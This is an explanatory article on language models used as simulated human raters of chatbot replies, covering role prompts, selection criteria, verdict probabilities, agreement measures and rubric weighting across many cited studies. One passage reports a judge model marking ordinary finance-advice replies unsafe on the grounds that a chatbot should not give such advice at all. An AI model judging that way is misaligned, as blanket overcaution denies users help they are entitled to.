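# Language models as simulated human raters of dialogue replies, and the effect of role prompts on their choices

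## What is a simulated rater, and how does it pick a reply?

A simulated rater is a language model that takes the place of a person in judging which of several chatbot replies people would prefer. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, so the program behind a chatbot can also compare chatbot replies if its instructions describe that task. Researchers call a language model that scores or compares replies a model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A simulated rater is a model judge instructed to choose as a person or group of people would.

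A simulated rater receives a dialogue that has reached the chatbot's turn, along with two or more candidate replies. Unlike a maths question, most conversation has no answer that a program can check. If someone mentions that their sister has stopped calling, sympathy, advice, or a question about what happened could all be fine. The usual standard for such cases is what people prefer, so somebody has to find out which reply that is.

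### Why developers collect choices, and why models took over some of the work

Preference data are records of people's choices between replies, each holding a dialogue, the reply a rater chose and the reply the rater passed over. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read before they decide, gives an example in which a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One reply suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digresses into mayonnaise and its use as a weapon. The rater was asked to pick the more helpful reply and chose the one about mayonnaise. Preference data contain a fair number of choices that another reader would find odd.

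Developers use these records to compare chatbots and to train them. The best-known comparison is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type any prompt, receive replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. The researchers chose votes between pairs over scores because it is hard to get so many strangers to use a scoring scale in the same way. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, then turns the votes into a ranking. It assigns each chatbot a strength s and sets the probability that chatbot 1 beats chatbot 2 at 1 / (1 + e^(s2 − s1)). Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%.

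Votes from volunteers are free, but they come slowly and only on the questions that volunteers bring. Developers who use paid raters have to pay again each time they change the chatbot. In one dialogue project from 2023, five crowdworkers judged each pair of replies. Each judgment took about 25 seconds and the workers earned an average of $23 an hour, so each pair cost about 80 cents before fees. Graduate students who fact-checked replies for Chiang and colleagues took longer, at three to five minutes per comparison.

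That expense is the main reason models replaced some human raters. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued that the judgements of models such as GPT-4 should be close to human ones because developers had already trained these models on human feedback. To test this, they wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes by 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other. Others took up the argument, and by 2024 *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, a survey of role-playing in language models by Tseng, Huang and colleagues, described evaluation by strong models as "a de facto framework".

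Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) got a less encouraging result with ordinary chat that same year. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, they tried to improve BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta, by learning from users' reactions. They hoped to save money by having GPT-3.5 choose between the old chatbot's reply and the new one's. On 200 comparisons that the researchers had also judged, the model's choice matched theirs in 64.5% of cases, and in 14% it picked the reply they had rejected. The majority vote of five crowdworkers matched the researchers in 86% of cases and reversed their choice in 6.5%, so Pang and colleagues went back to paying people. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 of 2023, so neither study's percentage is much evidence of how well a current model would judge replies. Most of the gap between the two results comes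 from how the two teams counted.

### Better, preferred by this person, preferred by most

Researchers can ask a model judge which reply is better, which one a particular person would choose, or which one most people would choose. These questions sound alike, and published work often shifts between them, but checking the answer to each requires a different kind of evidence.

Zheng and colleagues prompt a model to act as an impartial judge of quality and decide which reply is better. The model applies whatever standard of quality its prompt and training supply. It should mark down a reply that contains a factual mistake, even if every human reader would have missed it.

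The correct answer to "Which would this person choose?" is whatever that person actually chose, even if the choice was a mistake or a whim. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a method built to answer this question. The model receives examples of one evaluator's past judgements and first predicts whether that evaluator would have any preference between two new replies. If it predicts a preference, it gets a second prompt to predict which reply the evaluator would prefer. People can also do this task. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a person and then judged which of two answers to a coding request served that person better. Their instructions said that correctness was not the criterion, so they could choose the answer with the worse code.

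The question "Which would most people choose?" is about a group preference, which summarizes many people's choices as either the winning reply or the share of people who chose each reply. This summary can be stable even when individuals disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human choices between ways of placing advertisements in chatbot replies, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the preferences in each half. The halves matched closely, with a reliability of 0.966 for advertisements without a label and 0.975 for those with one, where 1 is perfect.

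An experiment from law shows how one model can answer two of these questions differently. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT ruled on an appeal as a judge, and in a variant of the task it forecast how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the lower court's decision. It forecast 18 in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so its answer hardly changed when the facts became more or less sympathetic. As a judge, GPT upheld the decision more often than these forecasts implied. The study suggests that GPT may have relied on the general knowledge that appeal courts mostly uphold decisions. A simulated rater could take the same shortcut by choosing the kind of reply that is popular in general and paying little attention to the particular user.

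### One prompt, taken apart

In the invented prompt below, a person who has lost a job writes about an offer with lower pay, and the simulated rater chooses from three candidate replies.

| Part of the prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | The user writes: "I got laid off in March. A smaller company has offered me a job, but it pays about a fifth less than my old one. They want an answer by Friday and I don't know what to do." |
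| Role prompt | "You are a human rater, an adult who sometimes uses a chatbot for everyday questions. Choose the reply that most people would want to receive here." |
| Selection criteria | "Look for a reply that fits what the user has said, is accurate, is warm, and helps with the decision." |
| Fallback rule | "If the best replies seem equal, choose the one that deals most directly with the user's last message. If no reply is acceptable, answer N." |
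| Candidate reply A | "I'm so sorry. Losing a job is hard, and an offer that feels like a step down can sting even when it's good news. Whatever you decide by Friday, it's no measure of what you're worth." |
| Candidate reply B | "Work out how many months your savings would last if you said no. If it's under four, I'd lean towards taking it. Before Friday, ask for a pay review after six months, in writing." |
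| Candidate reply C | "Which worries you more, living on the lower pay or getting stuck at that level? And is there anything else you're waiting to hear back from?" |
| Output format | "Answer with one letter: A, B, C or N." |

All three replies are defensible. A is kind but doesn't help with Friday. B is useful, though its four-month threshold is a guess made without any information about the person's rent or family. C may lead to the best advice in the end, but it gives none now.

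The role prompt assigns the model a role to play while judging. This can be a functional role, which is a job or an attitude (a strict reviewer, a first-time user), or a persona, which describes a person by age, country, tastes and so on. Tseng and colleagues list the general public, the critic and the news author among the roles that researchers have assigned to model judges. They also distinguish two uses of the word "persona". It can mean the character the model plays (role-playing) or the user the model has to serve without pretending to be them (personalisation). In the job-offer prompt, the line that gives the role also contains the question, which is about "most people". Replacing that question with "choose the better reply" would change the task, even if the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

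Selection criteria are the qualities the rater should look for. Zheng and colleagues listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Pang and colleagues, whose chatbot was meant more for company than for information, counted a reply as good if it was "sensible, engaging, and friendly". In the job-offer case, the first list would probably favour B, which has the most detail, and the second would probably help A and C.

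The fallback rule applies when the replies seem equal, when no reply is acceptable, or when the rater cannot tell which is better. Prompts often combine these cases. The prompt by Pang and colleagues called for "tie" whenever the two replies were "similarly good or bad", whereas Chatbot Arena gave visitors separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". A tie is a verdict that neither reply is better, so it differs from an abstention, where the rater declines to give any verdict. The job-offer prompt has no option to abstain.

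Many prompts also contain worked examples. Pang and colleagues included eight, each with written reasoning and an answer. Such examples can convey preferences that the criteria don't state. In one, a person says they like really greasy pizza. The first reply shares the enthusiasm, and the second asks what else the person enjoys. The answer given is the second reply, because it invites more conversation. Adding that example before the job-offer dialogue would probably make the rater more likely to choose C.

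### From the prompt to a verdict

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The same computation produces ordinary chat, and nothing in it is special to judging. Suppose that after the job-offer prompt the probabilities are 0.41 for B, 0.27 for A, 0.22 for C and 0.02 for N, with the remaining 0.08 spread over all other words. (These numbers are invented.) To get the probability of a verdict, one leaves out the other words and rescales:

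P(B) = 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.27 + 0.22 + 0.02) ≈ 0.45

A, C and N are about 0.29, 0.24 and 0.02. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives this formula for yes-or-no verdicts and sums over all the tokens that spell the same verdict.

The software can then choose an answer in several ways. If it always takes the most probable token, the verdict is B on every run. If it samples at random according to the probabilities, the verdict is B about 45% of the time. Either way, the single letter doesn't show whether B's probability was 0.45 or 0.99. For this reason, *Auditing the Judge* calls a sampled verdict a one-bit degradation of the probabilities. The 0.45 is only the model's probability for a letter. Whether it matches the share of people who would choose B has to be tested against real people's choices.

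Reading only the first token can mislead, because the model may not have been about to give a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, gave five small open models pairs of replies and asked for exactly one character. On one set of technical questions, the three Qwen3 models would have begun with some other word on 12% to 49% of pairs. Software can still force a choice by considering only the permitted letters. On those pairs, the forced letter nearly always matched the reply listed first, an extreme case of position bias (a tendency to choose a reply for its place in the list). On up to 5.5% of pairs, a model did open with a letter but then reasoned its way to the other reply.

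The model can also reason in writing before it gives its verdict. Zheng and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a short explanation first and the letter last. The probabilities at the final letter then depend on the text the model has just written. If it writes that the user has a deadline on Friday and needs something to act on, it will almost certainly choose B. On another run it might begin by noting that the user sounds lost and has not mentioned savings, which makes C the likely choice. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the verdict word as a transcription of a choice that the model has already made in prose. A probability of 0.98 at that point measures how well the letter fits the reasoning, and the other replies may still have had a real chance when the model began writing.

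Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o compare pairs of replies from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average spread of its verdicts was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. Once the model has written its reasoning, little uncertainty remains in the word that gives its verdict. Some of the uncertainty still appears as variation between runs, because the model can start a different line of reasoning each time.

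Reasoning mostly helps a model choose between two replies, but it can hurt when the model scores them. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with their reasoning mode on and off, and found that reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. For the largest of the models, accuracy rose from 60% to 79% on hard chat comparisons and from 77% to 96% on reasoning problems, but only from 95% to 96% on ordinary chat. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that reasoning mostly helped with choices between two replies, especially for small models. But when their judges gave scores and the researchers averaged over the score probabilities, the judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons, because reasoning reduced the fine differences that averaging would have picked up.

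Many models can no longer give a quick answer because they always reason first. *SLMJury* (2026), which compared small judge models on problems with known solutions, allowed 10 tokens for a quick verdict, and the models that always reason used all 10 on reasoning and never reached a verdict. Such models also need random sampling to work properly, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs.

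One option is to sample the model repeatedly and count the votes. Twenty draws from the job-offer probabilities would give roughly nine votes for B, six for A and five for C, with an occasional N. The tally shows how close the choice was, even when the software does not reveal probabilities. Voting does little to improve the verdicts, however. It raised the score of the largest Qwen model tested by Jayarao and colleagues from 60.1% to 61.7% on hard chat, at three times the computation. Voting evens out chance variation, but if the model favours detailed replies on every run, the majority will too.

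### Pairs, scores and lists

In the job-offer prompt, the rater chooses from a list of three replies. The rater could instead compare the replies two at a time, or score them one at a time.

Comparing three replies in pairs means judging A against B, A against C and B against C. Each pair is normally run in both orders to offset position bias, which makes six runs. Ten replies make 45 pairs and 90 runs. Scoring needs one run per reply, and the scores can be averaged directly. But if a model gives A a 7, B an 8 and C a 7, the scores don't show whether it prefers A or C. Zheng and colleagues noted that single scores may miss subtle differences and may drift if the judge model changes. In their data, GPT-4's scores still did well, though they produced more ties than its direct comparisons.

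Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can break some ties. If the model gives reply A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, the average is 7.4. Reply C, with an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8, averages 7.2, although 7 is the most likely score for both. Wang, Zhang and Choi found this average more accurate than the single most likely score or verdict in 92 of 120 cases. They also found that the best format depends on the judge. On RewardBench without written reasoning, GPT-4o was more accurate when comparing pairs (90.5%) than when scoring (88.0%), while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when scoring (79.3%) than when comparing pairs (68.6%).

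Choosing from a list takes one run but doesn't rank the losing replies. It can also produce a different winner than comparing replies in pairs, even if no one makes an error. If 100 people read the three job-offer replies, 45 might pick B, 30 A and 25 C, so B wins. If C is then removed and the 25 people who liked its conversational tone all prefer A to B, A wins by 55 to 45. Neither result is more correct than the other. A developer who wants to know which reply to show needs a different format from one who wants to know whether warmth beats advice.

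Models also introduce contradictions of their own. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had the same models score replies on a five-point scale and compare them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, scores and comparisons conflicted in 23% of cases, either because the reply with the lower score won the comparison or because only one of the two methods produced a tie. The comparisons also contradicted each other in about 15% of the small sets of replies that the researchers checked. In some of these sets, the model preferred the first reply to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. More often, it called two pairs equal but picked a winner in the remaining pair.

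### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of how well a simulated rater matches people is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters everyone, since two raters who toss coins over pairs of replies will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when it is perfect. If a model and a person agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

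Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. For each verdict, one multiplies the shares of items on which the two raters give it, then adds the products. If both raters choose the longer reply on half the items, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. If both choose it 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the difference between observed agreement and kappa "kappa deflation" and treats it as worth reporting for every judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a dataset with 80% observed agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

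Some researchers think kappa's correction for chance agreement goes too far when one verdict dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately lopsided test sets, because kappa can fall sharply there even when the raters agree on nearly everything. It reports raw agreement and two other corrected measures instead. Reporting raw agreement, kappa and the share of each verdict together seems sensible, so that readers can see whether one verdict dominates.

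With these tools, the two results from 2023 look much more alike. Zheng and colleagues' headline figure of more than 80% agreement leaves out ties. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of non-tied votes, and people agreed with each other in 81%. The 85% figure covers 859 of 1,343 votes, because it excludes every tie and every case where GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order of the replies. With all votes included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50% without ties and 33% with them. Putting those baselines into the formula gives GPT-4 roughly 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

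Pang and colleagues counted ties from the start, so their 64.5% is comparable with the 66%. Their table of verdicts gives a kappa of about 0.46. GPT-3.5 on social chat and GPT-4 on test questions scored within a few hundredths of each other, but the human baselines differed. Zheng and colleagues compared one person's vote with another's and found 63% agreement. Pang and colleagues compared the majority vote of five crowdworkers with their own careful labels and found 86% agreement, a kappa of about 0.79. A majority of five is steadier than any one member's vote, so this baseline was harder for the model to match. The criteria and the dialogues also differed, and the published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

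About half of GPT-3.5's mismatches with the researchers were cases where it named a winner and they saw a tie. The researchers called 31.5% of the pairs ties, and GPT-3.5 only 17%. A judge that is unreliable on single pairs can still identify the chatbot people prefer when its verdicts are averaged over many pairs. For the chatbot that Pang and colleagues had tuned towards joyful user reactions, crowdworkers preferred the new reply to the old one by 36.5% to 27%, and GPT-3.5 preferred it by 50.5% to 35.5%.

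People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies on a five-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better. Ten of them repeated their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, but the figures suggest that a model matching someone's slight preferences on 59% of items would do about as well as that person did after three days.

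## Do the written criteria control the choice?

The criteria in the job-offer prompt include warmth and help with the decision. A rater who takes both seriously can still be torn, because reply A is the warmest and reply B gives the most help. Criteria can change what the model notices in each reply (its perception) and how much each thing it notices counts towards the verdict (its weighting). Two raters who agree that A is warmer and B more helpful will still choose differently if one puts warmth first and the other puts help first.

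### What models notice and how they weigh it

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to measure perception and weighting separately. They collected 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public datasets and had 21 model judges choose the better reply in each pair. In separate runs, each judge chose which reply had more of a given attribute, regardless of which was better. There were 87 attributes, including clarity, warmth, verbosity and factual accuracy. Every judge answered each attribute question twice, with the order of the replies swapped, for a total of 182.7 million runs. All the judges were models with public weights, from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion, so the study did not include closed models such as Claude or GPT.

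When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Both figures exclude the two smallest judges, which picked whichever reply came second about 80% of the time. In one pair of replies about home workouts, 8 judges preferred the first reply and 11 the second. All 19 rated the second reply more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently rated the first more insightful.

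To estimate the weighting, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each judge's choices:

P(judge chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w1·d1 + w2·d2 + … + w87·d87

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in reply A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Each w is an attribute's weight, and b is a general lean towards A. Fitting the model finds the weights that best reproduce the judge's actual choices. Suppose a judge finds A warmer and B more specific, and notices no other difference. If b is 0 and the weights are 0.5 for warmth and 1.2 for specificity, then s is −0.7 and the judge chooses A with a probability of 0.33. Swapping the two weights raises the probability to 0.67, although the judge has noticed the same differences.

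The fitted weights differed considerably between judges. Cao and colleagues repeated the fits using the judges' majority judgement of each attribute, so that differences in perception could not affect the weights. The average correlation between two judges' weights was then 0.575. Weights fitted to different halves of one judge's data matched much better, with a reliability of at least 0.87 for every judge, so noise alone does not explain the differences. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights predicted about 82% of a judge's own choices, but they only summarize its behaviour, and the model may combine attributes differently internally.

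The 85.9% figure overstates how similarly the judges perceived the replies. It counts only comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which was about 22% of the possible comparisons when the winners differed. Using only each judge's first answer, agreement fell to 69.5%. With first answers across all pairs, the judges agreed on attributes no more often than on winners (76.5% against 76.7%). Agreement also depended heavily on the attribute. Judges that chose different winners agreed 96% of the time about which reply was wordier, but only 64% of the time about which was more factually accurate.

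In another check, Cao and colleagues replaced a judge's attribute judgements with those of Qwen3.5-27B but kept the judge's own weights. The logistic model's accuracy in predicting that judge's choices fell from 82% to 74%. Replacing the weights and keeping the attribute judgements lowered it only to 80%. As the researchers point out, the two swaps are not the same size, so the test can't show which stage matters more. The results still make it hard to argue that judges differ only in their weighting.

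Some criteria leave more room for interpretation than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models check chatbot replies on subjects such as finance. Unlike the other judges, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these replies unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all. The researchers also translated the replies into five languages to test whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. On this kind of advice, verdicts were most consistent on whether a reply contained warnings or an explanation, which the judges could check against the text, and least consistent on cultural sensitivity. For the job-offer prompt, "asks the user a question" would probably produce more consistent verdicts than "is warm".

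### Do people also notice the same things?

Cao and colleagues ran a human study with seven raters and 23 pairs of replies, 21 of which they had chosen because the models disagreed about them. On those 21 pairs, two raters agreed about the winner 57.6% of the time and about attributes 92.8% of the time. The researchers chose two or three attributes to ask about for each pair, and the raters gave their overall choice first, which may have influenced their answers about attributes. The study shows that people can agree about what is in two replies and still prefer different ones, but it is too small and selective to show how often this happens.

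The results look different in MultiPref, a larger dataset in which four people compared each pair of replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied the rule that a reply wins if it is at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one. The rule contradicted a person's overall preference in only 0.6% of 2,707 cases when applied to that person's own criterion scores, but in 28.8% of the same cases when applied to the average scores of the other three people.

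The rule was the same both times, so the increase came from differences in how people scored the criteria. Some people may have preferred a reply and then scored it higher on everything, which would make their own scores seem to predict their choice unusually well. The criteria were also much broader than most of the 87 attributes. "Helpful" can mean detailed to one person and brief to another, so deciding which reply is more helpful already involves some weighting.

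### Naming a criterion does not set its weight

Pan and colleagues give an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. Reply A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost, while reply B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric (a written set of criteria) has four criteria: the reply names two travel options, mentions cost, selects one option, and uses at most 12 words. A meets the first two and B meets the last two. The rubric is compatible with weights of 0.35 for each of the first two criteria and 0.15 for each of the others, in which case A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. It is equally compatible with the reverse weights, in which case B wins by the same margin.

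A rubric determines the choice only if the same reply wins under every set of weights the rubric allows. If the weights can be any positive numbers, that reply has to be at least as good as the others on every criterion and better than each of them on at least one. When the winner depends on the weights, a judge that names a winner has to make its own assumption about which criteria matter more. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't state the assumption.

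One experiment tested whether models acting as judges would decline to pick a winner when told to. The models saw only which reply was better on each of five criteria. They were instructed to call the result undecided when the criteria conflicted, and not to choose the reply that won on more criteria. Six open models, with reasoning switched off where they had it, got every clear case right but named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same reply in both presentation orders, that reply had won on more criteria, as the banned rule would predict. In a further test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the prompt's instructions only twice in 9,720 judgements.

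Pan and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, on full replies. The model never named a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs when the prompt stated the rule, but it named one in 44% of them when the prompt left the trade-offs open. In about two-thirds of those verdicts, it didn't mention the assumption behind its choice. A strong model can evidently follow a trade-off if the prompt states it.

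Even then, it may not score the criteria as people do. On 23 MultiPref pairs, all four people had found the same conflict between criteria, so GPT-6.1-sol should have named no winner under the rule, but it named one in 16 of 45 valid runs. In those 16 runs, the model's own scores showed no conflict, and its verdict followed correctly from them.

When the written criteria conflict, a simulated rater usually has no option to leave the choice undecided, and people also choose without explaining their trade-offs. So a model that decides for itself how much each criterion counts isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, but the developer can't assume that it weighs the criteria as the people it stands in for would.

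Many choices don't depend on how the criteria are weighted. Pan and colleagues looked at 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judged replies on four criteria and chose an overall winner. In 78% of the comparisons, one reply was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and people who chose a winner nearly always chose that reply. In the other 22%, either each reply was better on at least one criterion or the two tied on all four. Requiring every criterion to have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 2.5% of the comparisons, with an error rate of 3.9%, compared with 0.9% for the original 78%.

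### Fitting the weights to known choices

Cao and colleagues tried changing the weights directly. They kept each judge's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to reference labels, which are the preferred replies recorded in each dataset. They used three-quarters of the data for fitting and the rest for testing. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset, RM-Bench, contributed to the rise because its labels were very easy to predict from style. Without it, the gain was 3.99 percentage points. People supplied the labels in nine of the 17 datasets, and AI models or benchmark designers supplied the rest, so 71.97% isn't a measure of agreement with people alone.

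For four of the judges, the researchers compared this method with an ordinary rubric. Both used the six attributes with the largest fitted weights for each judge and dataset. The rubric named these attributes as criteria in the prompt, while the method combined the judge's answers about them using fitted weights.

| Judge | Unchanged | Six criteria named in the prompt | Same six with fitted weights |
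|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

Naming the criteria helped all four judges, but fitting the weights helped three of them more. With Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric raised agreement with the labels even though it moved the judge's weights further from those that best fit the labels.

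With fitted weights, judging six attributes takes 12 runs per pair if the judge sees the replies in both orders, and judging all 87 takes 174. The method also needs some known choices to learn from, although in a test on three datasets most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256. The weights may not carry over to other conversations, since choosing the wordier reply matched the labels 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another.

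### Reversing and rewording the criteria

If a criterion controls the verdict, reversing the criterion should reverse the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote criteria. They used 1,000 conversations with replies from two models, Gemma and Llama, and had another model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge for both sets of replies was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is now old. Its verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's replies and 32.2% for Llama's.

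In most of the other cases, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as not met. Some of these verdicts could be fair, since a reply that never mentions antibiotics neither recommends them nor advises against them. But the judge also did badly when Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and varied the reply, having a model write one that met the criterion and one that violated it. The verdict changed as it should in 37.7% of 493 pairs, and changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%. Bagaria and colleagues didn't test a stronger judge, but GPT-6.1-sol's success with a written rule suggests that one would do much better.

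Newer models can still misapply negative criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested several judges on a HealthBench criterion that a reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of questions, much like reply C in the job-offer prompt. Haiku correctly explained that the reply should fail, but its final answer was that the reply met the criterion. This was a single invented example, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. It would be safer to ask the judge whether the reply contains a follow-up question and have software reverse the answer.

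Rewording a criterion without changing its meaning should not change a judge's verdict. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items with two wordings of each instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers also repeated each prompt exactly. They measured the effect of rewording as the disagreement beyond what repetition alone produced.

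The average drop was 4.5 percentage points when models chose between two chatbot replies and 18.1 points when they scored a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Much of that difference came from the number of possible answers, since merging the five scores into "high" and "low" reduced the drop to 7.4 points. On choices between replies, Llama 4 Scout dropped 13 points, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 dropped about 2. After allowing for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that the average drop for these choices exceeded 2 points, their threshold for a meaningful effect.

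The judges included no OpenAI models, and the results for Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.7 on choices between replies were incomplete because funding ran out. Nobody independently checked that the paired wordings meant the same thing, so some of the measured negative effect may reflect real differences in meaning. An earlier version of the benchmark had worse problems, such as always listing the correct reply first. The researchers withdrew it and rebuilt the test from human-labelled data.

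The numbers in a rubric can matter too. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a scale but kept the description of each level. In all 35 combinations of judge and dataset, the new scores, once converted back, agreed with the original scores no better than those from a simple repeat did. GPT-4o mini had the largest drop in agreement on three of the datasets.

Giving the same verdict when the criteria are reworded is not evidence that a judge follows them. A judge that always chose the longer reply would score perfectly on a rewording test. It would fail a reversal test, which checks whether the choice changes when the criteria are reversed, so it would be useful to run one on current models.

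### Clearer criteria can produce the wrong kind of agreement

In October 2026, Han and Kim tried to reduce disagreement among five judges by rewriting unclear criteria. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim split each rubric into smaller parts, found the parts on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. They used human ratings only to check the result.

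On news summaries, the judges agreed with each other more after the rewriting. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two raters, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the same number of other parts had almost no effect, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed ones. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change, with a rank correlation of 0.501 before and 0.494 after.

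The other two datasets showed no clear gain of either kind. They were HealthBench and a set of ordinary dialogue replies that people had rated on qualities such as how natural and engaging they were. On the dialogue replies, alpha rose from 0.659 to 0.685, less than the minimum increase Han and Kim had decided in advance to count, and the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.730 to 0.735.

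The likely explanation is that an unclear criterion can be read in several ways, and disagreement between models doesn't show which reading people had in mind. "Engaging", for example, could mean lively or likely to keep the conversation going. If a model rewrites the criterion to mean one of these, the judges will agree more, even if the human raters meant the other. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear parts, then settling their meaning with a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to raters.

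### When criteria help

Examples, and a separate run for each criterion, have improved models' agreement with people in other tests. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score student essays and check how well replies followed instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put everything in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.439 when it scored all the criteria in one run, and 0.554 with separate runs, added context and three example essays. Llama benefited more from separate runs than from examples, which sometimes lowered its agreement.

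Judging each criterion in a separate run made a bigger difference for instruction following, where each criterion was a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when it answered all the questions together and 0.464 when it answered them one at a time. Answering them together made both models heavily biased towards "yes".

Human raters have a similar problem, the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores on every criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason to judge criteria separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "rubric interference" for cases where a verdict on one criterion changes because of the other criteria in the same prompt.

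When a judgement is split into separate questions, the answers still have to be combined. GPT-4o agreed with people more when it gave a single overall score for instruction following (0.536) than when it answered separate questions. Huynh and colleagues suspect this was because they combined the answers using the share of "yes" answers, which gives every question the same weight. Their tests did not include dialogue, and the two models they tested are now well behind the best available.

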